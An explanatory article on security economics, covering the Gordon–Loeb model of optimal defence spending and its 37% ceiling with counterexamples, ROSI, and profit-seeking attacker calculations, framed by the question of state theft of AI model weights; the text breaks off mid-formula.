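# Security economics: attacker return on investment, optimal defence spending, and state theft of AI model weights

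## What security economics tries to calculate

Security economics, also known as the economics of information security, is the study of how much to spend on protecting information and when a target is worth an attacker's effort. Its practitioners, who come from economics, accounting and computer science, treat a break-in as the result of choices made under costs and incentives, as well as a failure of technology. A defender, usually a firm, has to set a security budget knowing that no amount it can afford will make a breach impossible.

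### The defender's question

Perfect security is impractical. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, gave the example of a computer buried under thirty feet of earth and concrete, where neither thieves nor users can reach it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), they assumed that, for information people need to use, each extra dollar of protection lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings the chance to zero.

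An invented example shows what follows from those assumptions. A breach of a firm's customer database would cost it $1,000,000 in lost business and repairs, which is the potential loss (L). An attack is certain, and against the firm's present defences it has a 40% chance of success, which is the vulnerability (v). The expected loss (vL) is the product of the two, $400,000. This firm will lose either $1,000,000 or nothing, but a large number of firms in the same position would lose about $400,000 each on average. In this example, every $40,000 of new spending on defence halves the chance of a breach.

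| Total spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss that remains | Saving from the latest $40,000 | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | – | $400,000 |
| $40,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| $80,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| $120,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| $160,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $25,000 | $185,000 |
| $200,000 | 1.25% | $12,500 | $12,500 | $212,500 |

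Economists call the saving from one more step of spending its marginal benefit, and the price of that step its marginal cost. Here the marginal cost is always $40,000. The first step saves $200,000 and the third still saves $50,000, so all three are worth taking. A fourth would save only $25,000, so the firm should stop at $120,000, where the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss is lowest. It still has a 5% chance of losing a million dollars, but each further reduction in that chance would cost more than it saves.

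The conclusion holds for a firm that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, not how widely outcomes vary. Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with two investments, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first either gains $200,000 or loses $100,000, and the second gains either $40,000 or $60,000. Both average a gain of $50,000, so a risk-neutral investor would value them equally, but most people would want extra compensation to take the first. In the invented case, a risk-neutral firm treats its remaining 5% risk of losing $1 million like a bill for $50,000. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, its owners will spend more on defence.

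Gordon and Loeb thought it fair to assume risk neutrality in most security decisions, and they excluded the rest from their model. The model assumes that losses have an upper limit, and they state that it is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases in which a loss could be catastrophic.

### The attacker's question

An attacker faces the same probability of success but different gains and costs. Suppose a buyer would pay $300,000 for the customer database, and each attempt to steal it costs the thief $20,000 in labour, tools and risk of arrest. Against the original defences, an attempt has a 40% chance of success, so it brings in $120,000 on average. After the firm spends $80,000 on defence, the average falls to $30,000, which still covers the thief's costs. If the firm spends $120,000, the average falls to $15,000, less than the cost of an attempt, and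 a thief who only wants money will look for another target.

This also changes the defender's calculation. The table's expected loss of $50,000 at a budget of $120,000 is correct only if the thief attacks. If the thief stays away, the expected loss is zero. Likewise, the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model can lower the chance that an attack succeeds but can't influence whether anyone tries.

A thief can gain far less than the victims lose. The Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. According to *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012), a history of the field by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, Rustock earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that for every dollar the operators made, everyone else bore about $100 in costs. A defender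 that knows only how much it could lose therefore knows little about how hard anyone will try to cause that loss.

### Annual loss expectancy and return on security investment

Security managers made calculations of this kind decades before the field had a name. In 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards told federal agencies, in *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*, to multiply the estimated loss from each threat by the estimated probability of that loss in a given year. The product is the annual loss expectancy. In the Bureau's example, power cuts at a computer centre could cause delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours or a day. These would cost $3,000, $21,000, $67,000 and $260,000 respectively, with annual probabilities of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09, so the expected loss is $38,860 a year. Under the guidelines, a safeguard should cost less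 per year than the expected loss it removes, and the agency should choose the mix of safeguards with the lowest total cost.

The method suited power cuts better than crime. The National Bureau of Standards conceded that the loss from theft of information is "difficult to quantify" and that the probability of human acts is not easy to estimate. In its fraud example, an analyst first estimated an expected loss of $155,000 a year from three programs that pay out money. The analyst then cut the estimate for the same programs to $20,000 after reconsidering how often an embezzler would strike and how much he would take.

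Five years later, the National Bureau of Standards responded to this uncertainty by asking for less precision. Its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which drew on Robert Courtney's work at IBM, had analysts round both the damage and the frequency of an event to factors of ten. An event that costs about $100,000 and happens once in three years has an annual loss expectancy of about $30,000, and it makes no practical difference whether the damage is $110,000 or $145,000. The guideline also had analysts ask how much an intruder could gain from a system, and it called limiting the profit from dishonesty the best deterrent to white-collar crime. However, its formula, damage times frequency, has no term for that profit.

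Return on security investment, or ROSI, turns the annual loss expectancy into a ratio that a finance department can set beside other projects. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* gives the traditional formula as

ROSI = (ALE × M − C) / C

where ALE is the annual loss expectancy, M the fraction of it that a safeguard prevents, and C the cost of the safeguard. The "return" is an odd one, because the firm earns nothing. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), points out that security usually prevents losses and does not bring in profit, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, called the term a misnomer.

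A more practical problem is that a single ratio for the whole programme doesn't show what the last dollars buy, which a manager needs to know to find the right budget. If the expected loss of $400,000 in the invented case is an annual figure, the first $40,000 of spending has a ROSI of 400%, the best budget of $120,000 has a ROSI of 192%, and a budget of $200,000, which is clearly too large, still has a ROSI of 94%. So a manager who picks the highest ratio will spend too little, and one who approves anything with a positive ratio will spend too much.

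Managers also lacked the data to fill in the formula. *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending*, a 2002 article in CIO magazine, quotes one interviewee who had spent $110,000 and got only the assurance "You're good" in return. Published loss figures were little help. One tally put the cost of computer crime from 1997 to 2001 at $1,004,135,495. Schneier told CIO that the figure was "crap", and Bill Spernow, the chief information security officer of the Georgia Student Finance Commission, said that it had no methodology behind it. The article does describe researchers who had plotted returns against spending. Their curve rose steeply and then flattened, and they hoped to use it to find an optimal budget.

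### How the field began

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to poor technology. He had been puzzled, in a 1994 paper, that American banks spent less on security than British ones although they bore more of the liability for card fraud. In May 2000 the economist Hal Varian suggested to him that the law was to blame, because it shielded British banks from the cost of their own carelessness. American banks had to prove a customer wrong about a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had less fraud for less money because they spent it more effectively. Economists call a cost that falls on people other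 than the decision-maker an externality, and externalities became one of the main subjects of security economics.

In the same paper, Anderson uses a numerical example to argue that attack is easier than defence. He imagines a large system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who can test for ten million hours a year will find thousands, but will probably miss the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it after a year at 10%, but his inputs imply only about 1%, which strengthens his point. Even if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, he adds, the attacker needs only a hundred helpers to be back in the same position. The argument depends on the number of bugs being very large. Anderson allows that a defender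 could escape it by keeping the critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly, or by finding one repair that removes many bugs at once.

About 17 people heard the paper at a conference in December 2001, by Anderson's count. In June 2002 he and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security at Berkeley, which brought together people who had been working on these problems separately. Gordon and Loeb published their article that November. They complained that earlier work gave managers little general guidance on how much to spend, and showed that, under stated conditions, the best budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The model is still widely used. Active Cyber (2026) counts more than 2,100 citations of it, over 160 of them since 2025.

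Later models were built for other purposes. In *A Framework for Classifying and Comparing Models of Cyber Security Investment*, Rue, Pfleeger and Ortiz (2007) of the RAND Corporation compared Gordon and Loeb's accounting model, a game-theory model in which many users share one system and each decides how much effort to put into it, and a model of what intellectual property theft costs the whole US economy. The models make different assumptions about what defenders want, what attackers are after and what data exist. Rue and colleagues concluded that no model could guide investment on its own, and they advised decision-makers to use several together.

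### Model weights

Assumptions about the attacker matter a great deal when the asset is an AI model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one, but a developer cannot recall a complete copy of the weights. The most capable thief may be a state that wants the model for power or security and may not care whether the theft makes money.

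The older methods were already weak at these points. The Bureau's analysts could not put a firm price on stolen information, and Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses and national assets out of their model. In the invented case, $120,000 of defence sent the thief elsewhere only because the thief wanted nothing except the $300,000. The questions are therefore how much a defender should spend, when an attack is worthwhile, and whether the answers for profit-seeking criminals still hold when a state tries to steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.

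## The Gordon–Loeb model of optimal security spending

The table for the invented customer database moved in steps of $40,000 and assumed that each step halves the chance of a breach. The Gordon–Loeb model replaces those steps with a smooth curve and uses calculus to find the best budget. Lawrence Gordon told Chris Daly, in *Learn the Fundamentals of the Gordon-Loeb Cyber Investment Model* (2016), that he and Martin Loeb searched for a rigorous model of this kind in the summer of 1999, found none, and built their own. Gordon and Loeb (2002) published it in *ACM Transactions on Information and System Security*.

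### The inputs

The model covers one decision by one firm about one "information set", such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website. Three numbers describe it:

- λ, the loss to the firm if a breach occurs;
- t, the threat probability, which is the chance that anyone attempts a breach;
- v, the vulnerability, defined as in the customer-database case.

Before any new spending, the expected loss is vtλ. The firm in the model can't change t, so Gordon and Loeb combine t and λ into one term, L = tλ, which they call the potential loss. If a breach would cost $1,000,000 and the chance of an attempt is 40%, L is $400,000. When an attack is certain, as in the customer-database case, L is the cost of a breach.

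The vulnerability in the model already reflects the firm's existing protection, and z is what the firm chooses to spend on top of that protection. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that a firm that sets z at zero keeps its existing defences. The model therefore gives the amount to add to the security budget, not the size of the whole budget.

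Gordon and Loeb's model also assumes a single period, so it ignores the timing of attacks and spending, and a single threat. With several threats, the probabilities of loss can't simply be added. In their example, two independent threats have probabilities of 80% and 90%, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance of a loss is 16.28%, rather than the sum of 17%, because a second breach does no further damage.

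### Assumptions about what spending achieves

The breach probability function, S(z, v), is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb place three conditions on it:

- **A1:** S(z, 0) = 0. Information that nobody can breach stays that way whatever the firm spends.
- **A2:** S(0, v) = v. Without new spending, the chance of a breach stays at v.
- **A3:** S_z < 0 and S_zz > 0 for any v between 0 and 1, and S approaches zero as z grows without limit.

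S_z is the slope of the curve, the change in the breach probability per extra dollar. Under A3, this slope is negative and flattens as spending rises, which matches the diminishing returns in the customer-database table.

A3 also implies that the first dollar improves security, which would be false if a firm had to buy an expensive system before getting any benefit. Gordon and Loeb answer that most firms already have firewalls and technical staff, and that a little more staff time should bring a little more security. They accept that firms often buy security in large pieces, and they treat the smooth curve as an approximation.

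### Where the firm should stop

The benefit of spending z is the expected loss it removes, [v − S(z, v)]L. Subtracting the cost gives the net benefit:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The net benefit is greatest where its slope with respect to z is zero. Calling the best budget z*, this condition is

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

The left side is the marginal benefit of the last dollar, and the right side is its marginal cost. Under A3, each additional dollar saves less than the one before, so the two are equal at only one point.

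Maximising the net benefit is the same as minimising S(z, v)L + z, as Loeb (2014) notes in *Economic Aspects of Cybersecurity*. The last column of the customer-database table gives this sum, which is lowest, at $170,000, for the listed budget of $120,000. If the breach probability falls smoothly, still halving with every $40,000, the condition gives an optimal budget of about $112,000. The total cost is then about $169,400, so choosing only from the table's budgets adds about $600.

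Several results don't depend on the exact formula for S. The best budget rises with L, which grows when a breach would cost more or an attack is more likely. The budget is always less than the expected loss vL, since security can't save more than that. If the first dollar spent saves a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing. The effect of vulnerability on the budget, however, does depend on the formula for S. Gordon and Loeb chose two formulas, which lead to opposite advice about the most vulnerable assets.

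### Class I functions

In Class I, the breach probability falls as a power of spending:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

The constants α (above zero) and β (at least 1) measure how productive security spending is. Putting the slope of this function into the condition for the best budget gives αβvL = (αz* + 1)^(β+1), and therefore

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

The firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability v is at or below 1/(αβL). Above that level, the best budget rises with v, but at a decreasing rate.

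The budget rises with vulnerability because a given sum cuts every breach probability by the same proportion. If β = 1 and α = 0.00001, spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, from 90% to 45% for one asset or from 10% to 5% for another. If the potential loss is the same for both, the spending reduces the expected loss nine times as much for the more vulnerable asset.

With a potential loss of $400,000, the formula reduces to $100,000 × (2√v − 1). At v = 1, where any attack would succeed, the best budget is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. It lowers the chance of success to 50%, so the firm bears $100,000 of spending and $200,000 of remaining expected loss instead of $400,000. At v = 0.5 the best budget is $41,421, or 20.7% of an expected loss of $200,000. The chance of success falls only to about 35%, and the firm comes out about $17,000 ahead. At v = 0.25 and below it should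 spend nothing. (At least one circulating copy of the article prints 0.52 as the vulnerability for the $41,421 budget, but the figures fit 0.5. At 0.52 the budget would be $44,222.)

These budgets depend heavily on α, which a firm has to estimate. At v = 0.5, halving α cuts the best budget from $41,421 to zero, because even the first dollar spent then reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Doubling α raises the budget to $50,000, but multiplying the original α by eight lowers it to $37,500, because spending is then so effective that the firm needs less of it. Gordon (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, writes that estimating the model's inputs is "as much an art as it is a science".

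### Class II functions

In Class II, the breach probability falls exponentially with spending:

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

The same condition for the best budget gives

z* = ln[1 / (−αvL ln v)] / (α ln v)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The firm should spend nothing if −αvL ln v, the saving from its first dollar, is 1 or less. This saving is small when v is close to zero and also when v is close to 1.

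With α again at 0.00001, spending $100,000 squares the breach probability, which lowers a 50% chance to 25% but a 90% chance only to 81%. With a potential loss of $400,000, the first reduction is worth $100,000 and the second $36,000. At 90%, the first dollar saves about 38 cents in expected losses and every later dollar saves less, so the firm should spend nothing on that asset. At 50%, the first dollar saves about $1.39, and each additional dollar saves more than it costs until spending reaches $47,123.

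The table compares the best budgets for the two classes, with α = 0.00001, a potential loss of $400,000 and, for Class I, β = 1.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best budget, Class I | Best budget, Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $100,000 | $0 | $23,562 |
| 0.50 | $200,000 | $41,421 | $47,123 |
| 0.75 | $300,000 | $73,205 | $0 |
| 0.90 | $360,000 | $89,737 | $0 |

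For Class II, Gordon and Loeb say that spending pays when vulnerability is roughly between 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of information above that range is the news that a company wants to sell one of its business units. So many employees and business contacts could leak it that even mild protection would cost too much. They advise managers to sort information by vulnerability and normally to concentrate on what is moderately vulnerable.

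That advice is only as reliable as the Class II formula, and Gordon and Loeb chose both formulas largely because they are simple. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that there is no reason to think any function in either class describes how real vulnerabilities respond to spending. Gordon told Daly that he and Loeb had validated the model with a simple simulation, but that testing it in a real organisation is difficult because the model describes averages, which appear only over many repeated trials. Whichever formula is used, high vulnerability alone is not a reason to spend, and the firm has to ask how much of the expected loss its money would remove.

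Class II budgets also depend on how v is defined. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, includes the threat in v, so v becomes the overall probability of a breach. This makes no difference under Class I, because S is proportional to v, but under Class II it can change whether any spending is worthwhile. Suppose a breach would cost $1,000,000, the chance of an attack is 40%, an attack has a 90% chance of success, and α is still 0.00001. The expected loss is $360,000 under either definition. The best budget is zero if the threat is included in L, as in the 2002 paper, but about $127,000 if it is included in v, which becomes 0.36.

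### An attacker who never reacts

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat probability fixed because they expect a firm to have more influence over its vulnerability than over who attacks it. They note that if every employee with access to the information counts as a threat, the firm can reduce the threat by restricting access, but their model does not include this choice. They also acknowledge leaving out how attackers change their strategies when a firm improves its defences.

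In the $400,000 example, suppose the potential loss comes from a 40% chance of attack and a breach that would cost $1,000,000. At v = 0.5, the firm spends $41,421 and cuts an attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 35%. In the model, the chance of an attack stays at 40%, so the model understates the value of the spending if some attackers would now give up and overstates it if they would come back with better tools.

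The firm, by contrast, adjusts its budget to the threat. If the chance of attack doubles to 80%, L doubles to $800,000 and the best budget rises from $41,421 to $100,000. Although the model itself is static, Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou now recommend that managers keep revising the attack probability, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as AI increases the number and scale of attacks, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).

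In Callegaro and colleagues' version of the Gordon–Loeb model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, so attacks come in clusters. The firm can raise its spending as soon as a cluster begins. But the rate of attacks depends only on time and earlier attacks, so a firm that has just doubled its defences faces as many attempts as one that has done nothing. Models in which the attacker also makes choices have to include the cost of an attack and the attacker's gain from it, neither of which is in the Gordon–Loeb model.

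### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result comes from dividing the best budget by the expected loss and asking how large the fraction can get. For Class I, with β fixed, its highest possible value is

[β / (β + 1)]^(β+1)

This is 25% when β = 1 and 29.6% when β = 2. As β grows, it approaches but never reaches 1/e, or about 36.79%, where e (about 2.718) is the base of natural logarithms. For Class II the fraction is (ln x)/x, where x stands for −αvL ln v. It peaks at exactly 1/e, when x = e.

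Gordon and Loeb state the result as a strict inequality, z* < vL/e, but their proof shows that Class II can reach the limit. If S belongs to Class I or Class II, the best additional spending is therefore at most 1/e of the expected loss, rather than always less than it. The result also requires that new security has no fixed cost. If the firm must pay a sum F before its spending has any effect, and the project is still worthwhile, its total spending rises by F/vL as a share of the expected loss.

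Gordon and Loeb's 37% of the expected loss is a ceiling on optimal spending, but writers often treat it as the optimum. *What should you pay to protect your data*, a 2018 article in the magazine Cyber World, reports that they "estimate the optimal figure at around 37%". In the $400,000 example with a Class I function and β = 1, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, and it is zero for an asset with a vulnerability of 0.25, so a firm that always spent 37% would overspend at every level of vulnerability.

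The best budget can be far below the model's ceiling. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an invented appliance maker whose most exposed database has an 80% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $80 million, so the ceiling is about $29 million. The example assumes that the first $1 million of spending cuts the chance of a breach from 80% to 10%. After $3 million, another million would save less than it costs, so the best budget is $3 million, under 4% of the expected loss. A database of the same value with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk more gradually there, which makes a fourth million worthwhile.

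Another common mistake is to take 37% of the full cost of a breach instead of 37% of the expected loss. Willemson describes the ceiling in his introduction as a share of the total value of the information, although his later definitions use the expected loss. If a breach would cost $1,000,000, the chance of attack is 40% and the vulnerability is 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000 and the ceiling is about $73,600. Taking 37% of the cost of a breach would instead give about $368,000. The best budget in the Class I example is $41,421.

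Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling in 2002 only for Class I and Class II functions. They noted that it also holds for at least one other formula, and left open whether it holds for every smooth function that meets A1 to A3. Willemson later showed that it does not, while others proved it for much wider families of functions.

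## When the 37% ceiling holds and when it fails

Under Gordon and Loeb's condition A3, each extra dollar of spending lowers the chance of a breach by fewer percentage points than the dollar before. This condition alone doesn't keep the best budget below 37% of the expected loss. The proofs of the ceiling also assume that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before.

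### Log-convexity

The table shows three invented curves for a database with a 40% chance of a breach. The figures in brackets give the share of the remaining risk that the latest $40,000 removes.

| Total spending | Halving curve | Class I curve (β = 1) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| $40,000 | 20% (50%) | 20% (50%) | 30% (25%) |
| $80,000 | 10% (50%) | 13.3% (33%) | 20% (33%) |
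| $120,000 | 5% (50%) | 10% (25%) | 10% (50%) |
| $160,000 | 2.5% (50%) | 8% (20%) | 0% (100%) |

The share stays constant on the halving curve and shrinks on the Class I curve. On the straight line it grows, because the same ten percentage points make up more and more of what is left. Mathematicians call the first two curves log-convex, meaning that the logarithm of the breach probability is a convex function of spending. For a smooth curve the condition is

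S_zz × S / (S_z)² ≥ 1

where S_zz is the rate at which the slope S_z changes. The left side equals 1 for every Class II function and 1 + 1/β for every Class I function, so both of Gordon and Loeb's classes qualify.

Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved independently that the ceiling holds for any log-convex breach function, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z*. The last dollar of that budget saves exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Under log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working back from z* to zero, the original expected loss must therefore have been at least

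vL ≥ R × e^(z*/R)

Rearranging gives z*/vL ≤ (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R). The right side has the form xe^(−x), which reaches its maximum of 1/e, about 37%, only at x = 1. The best budget can therefore equal 37% of the expected loss only if the firm spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose. On the halving curve, this happens at an expected loss of about $156,900, where the firm spends $57,700 and still expects to lose the same amount. At an expected loss of $400,000, the best budget is $112,000, or only 28% of the expected loss.

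Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. He imagines a list of independent protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor. For example, two protections that each stop half of all attacks would let a quarter through when used together. A sensible firm first buys the protections with the largest proportional effect per dollar, so each later dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. Lelarge lets the firm buy fractions of a protection to get an exactly log-convex curve.

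His reasoning suits layers of defence that an attacker has to pass one after another, but it fails when the attacker can choose between ways in. If a thief can use either of two unlocked doors, a firm can prevent the theft only by putting perfect locks on both. It should buy both locks or neither, and the pair is worth buying at any price below the expected loss.

Log-convexity guarantees the ceiling, but the ceiling can also hold without it. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, credit Baryshnikov with showing that log-convexity is necessary, but there is a counterexample. Suppose the breach probability follows a Class I curve with β = 1 until spending has removed nine-tenths of the risk, and then falls to zero in an almost straight line. The straight part isn't log-convex, yet the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected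 loss.

### Counterexamples

Willemson broke the ceiling in 2006 with a curve that reaches zero:

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from b upwards

Here b is the price of complete security, and k controls how sharply the curve bends. The log-convexity ratio for this curve is (k − 1)/k, which is always below 1. The best budget can be as high as [(k − 1)/k]^(k−1) of the expected loss, which is 44.4% when k = 3 and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. With k = 3 and an expected loss of $400,000, the best budget is largest when complete security costs about $533,000. It is then about $178,000 and reduces the expected loss to about $119,000.

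This curve violates A3, under which no finite sum reduces the chance of a breach to zero. Willemson thinks that firms can remove some threats completely, but his result doesn't depend on that. The best budget in the peak case is b/k, well short of b, so he can replace the end of the curve with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it, without changing the best budget.

To go beyond 50%, Willemson drops the requirement that S_zz be continuous, which lets k fall towards 1. The curve then approaches a straight line, and the best budget approaches 100% of the expected loss. He could have kept the requirement, because S_zz is discontinuous only at b and the new tail also removes that discontinuity. Some curves that meet A1 to A3 in full therefore justify spending almost the entire expected loss.

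Kjell Hausken, whom Willemson credits with the first counterexamples, showed that the ceiling can fail both for curves with diminishing returns and for curves without them. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, gives Hausken's logistic function as

S(z, v) = v / [1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)]

where γ and φ are positive constants. When γ is small, early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a great deal, and the benefit then tails off, a pattern that A3 rules out. With γ = 0.01 and φ = 0.00002, for example, the first $100,000 removes only 6% of the risk, but $200,000 removes 35% and $300,000 removes 80%. A firm with an expected loss of $360,000 should spend nothing. At $400,000 the best budget is about $319,000, or 80% of the expected loss.

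Krutilla and colleagues note in their review that Hausken also examined straight-line curves and curves with increasing returns. If such a curve reaches zero, the firm should either spend nothing or pay for complete security, which is worthwhile at any price below the expected loss. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou accept that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

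### Fixed costs

A fixed cost F adds F/vL to the firm's spending as a share of the expected loss, which can push that share above 37% even if the rest of the curve is log-convex. Gordon and Loeb also note that if F is large enough, the firm does best to spend nothing.

The customer database has an expected loss of $400,000. With no fixed cost, the best budget is about $112,000 and leaves the firm about $230,600 better off than spending nothing, so the firm should accept any fixed cost below that gain. A fixed cost of about $35,400 brings total spending to the 37% ceiling. A fixed cost of $200,000 is still worth accepting, and it brings the total to about $312,000, or 78% of the expected loss. If the fixed cost is $240,000, the firm should spend nothing.

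Whenever the firm goes ahead, it should spend $112,000 on top of the fixed cost, so the ceiling applies to that part of the budget but not to the total. A manager who capped the total at 37% would reject the project with the $200,000 fixed cost, even though the project would leave the firm about $30,600 better off.

### Spending over several periods

The one-period model in effect treats security as something a firm uses up at once. Krutilla and colleagues treat it as an asset, made up of software, equipment and trained staff. The asset loses a fraction δ of its value each year and ties up money that could earn a return r elsewhere. With a Class I function and an expected loss of vL per year, the best stock of security is

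K* = (1/α) × [(αβvL / (r + δ))^(1/(β+1)) − 1]

This matches Gordon and Loeb's formula when r + δ = 1, for instance when the asset loses all its value in a year and r is zero. If r + δ is lower, the firm should hold more security than the one-period model recommends.

The earlier Class I example had an expected loss of $200,000 and a best budget of $41,421. If that loss is expected every year, security loses 20% of its value a year and money earns 5%, the best stock of security is about $183,000. Maintaining it costs about $36,600 a year and reduces the remaining expected loss to $70,700 a year, instead of $141,400. The stock is worth 91% of a year's expected loss, but the 37% ceiling applies to its annual cost. Depreciation plus the forgone return comes to $45,700 a year, or 23% of the expected loss, so the ceiling holds.

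Callegaro and colleagues modelled attacks that come in clusters and measured how much a firm gains by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive. Their simulated firm faces about 60 attacks a year and would lose about $390,000 a year without new investment. Compared with the best constant rate of spending, the adaptive policy raised the net benefit by 15% for a firm that started with almost no security and by 2.6% for one that started with much more.

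The adaptive policy's advantage nearly disappeared against a plan that ignored clusters but used the correct average number of attacks. For a firm with no initial security, it was between 0.04% and 0.6%. That plan also varies spending over the year, so most of the gain over a constant rate seems to come from better timing rather than from reacting to attacks. Against a plan that assumed only 27 attacks a year, the adaptive policy's advantage was 7.6% to 11.4%. In this model, knowing the average number of attacks is therefore worth much more than tracking clusters.

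Callegaro and colleagues also conclude that clustering justifies much more investment. They compare attacks whose effect on the rate of later attacks fades slowly with attacks whose effect fades quickly. But slow fading also produces more attacks, about 61 a year compared with 33 by their formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. When they hold the average number of attacks constant, clustering raises the best rate of investment only slightly.

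New technology can also change the breach function. In *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021) consider software that detects intruders by their unusual behaviour. They model its arrival by raising β in the Class I function by 1, and argue that the firm will then need to spend less.

Their formula supports this only for firms with large expected losses. With α = 0.00001 and β rising from 1 to 2, the best budget falls if the expected loss is above $400,000 and rises if it is below that. For an expected loss of $800,000, the budget falls from about $183,000 to $152,000. For an expected loss of $200,000, it rises from about $41,400 to $58,700, because the technology makes more spending worthwhile. The new function still belongs to Class I, so the ceiling holds before and after the change. Percia David and colleagues did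 not simulate or test their model, and they expect the data on productivity to be hard to obtain.

### Measuring the inputs

The productivity of spending is the hardest input to estimate, and the Class I example showed how strongly the best budget depends on it. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that there is "no absolute procedure" for estimating how productive an extra dollar will be.

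Data on attacks and losses are also scarce. Callegaro and colleagues lacked reliable estimates for a single organisation, so they chose 60 attacks a year, in line with an industry survey. They also assumed that breaches during a burst of attacks cost no more than other breaches. They recognise that this may be false, but had too little public data on losses to model the connection.

Researchers don't agree on the general shape of the breach function. In his later paper, Willemson proposes a fourth condition, that if two assets receive the same spending, the one that began more vulnerable should remain the more vulnerable. The appliance maker example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* breaks this condition. Spending $1 million on each database cuts the chance of a breach from 80% to 10% for one, but only from 60% to 15% for another. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou justify such numbers by assuming that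 the most vulnerable systems have the easiest problems to fix.

In 2005 Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura used data from Japanese firms on viruses spread by email to compare Gordon and Loeb's two classes of function, and found that Class II fitted better. Willemson calls this support "rather remote". Tanaka and Matsuura tested no other functions, and they looked only at the ratio between breach probabilities at two levels of spending. Several different functions could produce the same ratio.

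Their comparison also can't test the 37% ceiling, because both classes are log-convex and the ceiling holds whichever fits better. Krutilla and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Farrow and Szanton, who treat the form of the breach function as an empirical question and find many possible functions that would allow optimal spending above 37%. To choose among them, researchers would need to measure the chance of a breach at several levels of spending and see whether each increase removes a shrinking or a growing share of the remaining risk.

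## How a profit-seeking attacker decides whether an attack pays

Even a perfectly measured breach function gives only the chance that an attack succeeds. Whether anyone attacks depends on what the attacker expects to gain. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as an economic choice in which a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. In Becker's account, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

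### The terms of the calculation

Becker writes the value of an offence to the offender as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money. U turns money into utility, the economist's measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person. The money value of a prison term includes lost earnings and the value the offender places on his freedom. For a risk-neutral offender the expression shrinks to Y − pf, the gain minus the average punishment.

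An intruder may also fail to get in. Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), therefore multiplied the loot by the chance of success before subtracting the expected punishment. With two further costs included, an attempt earns on average

S(G − k) − w − pf

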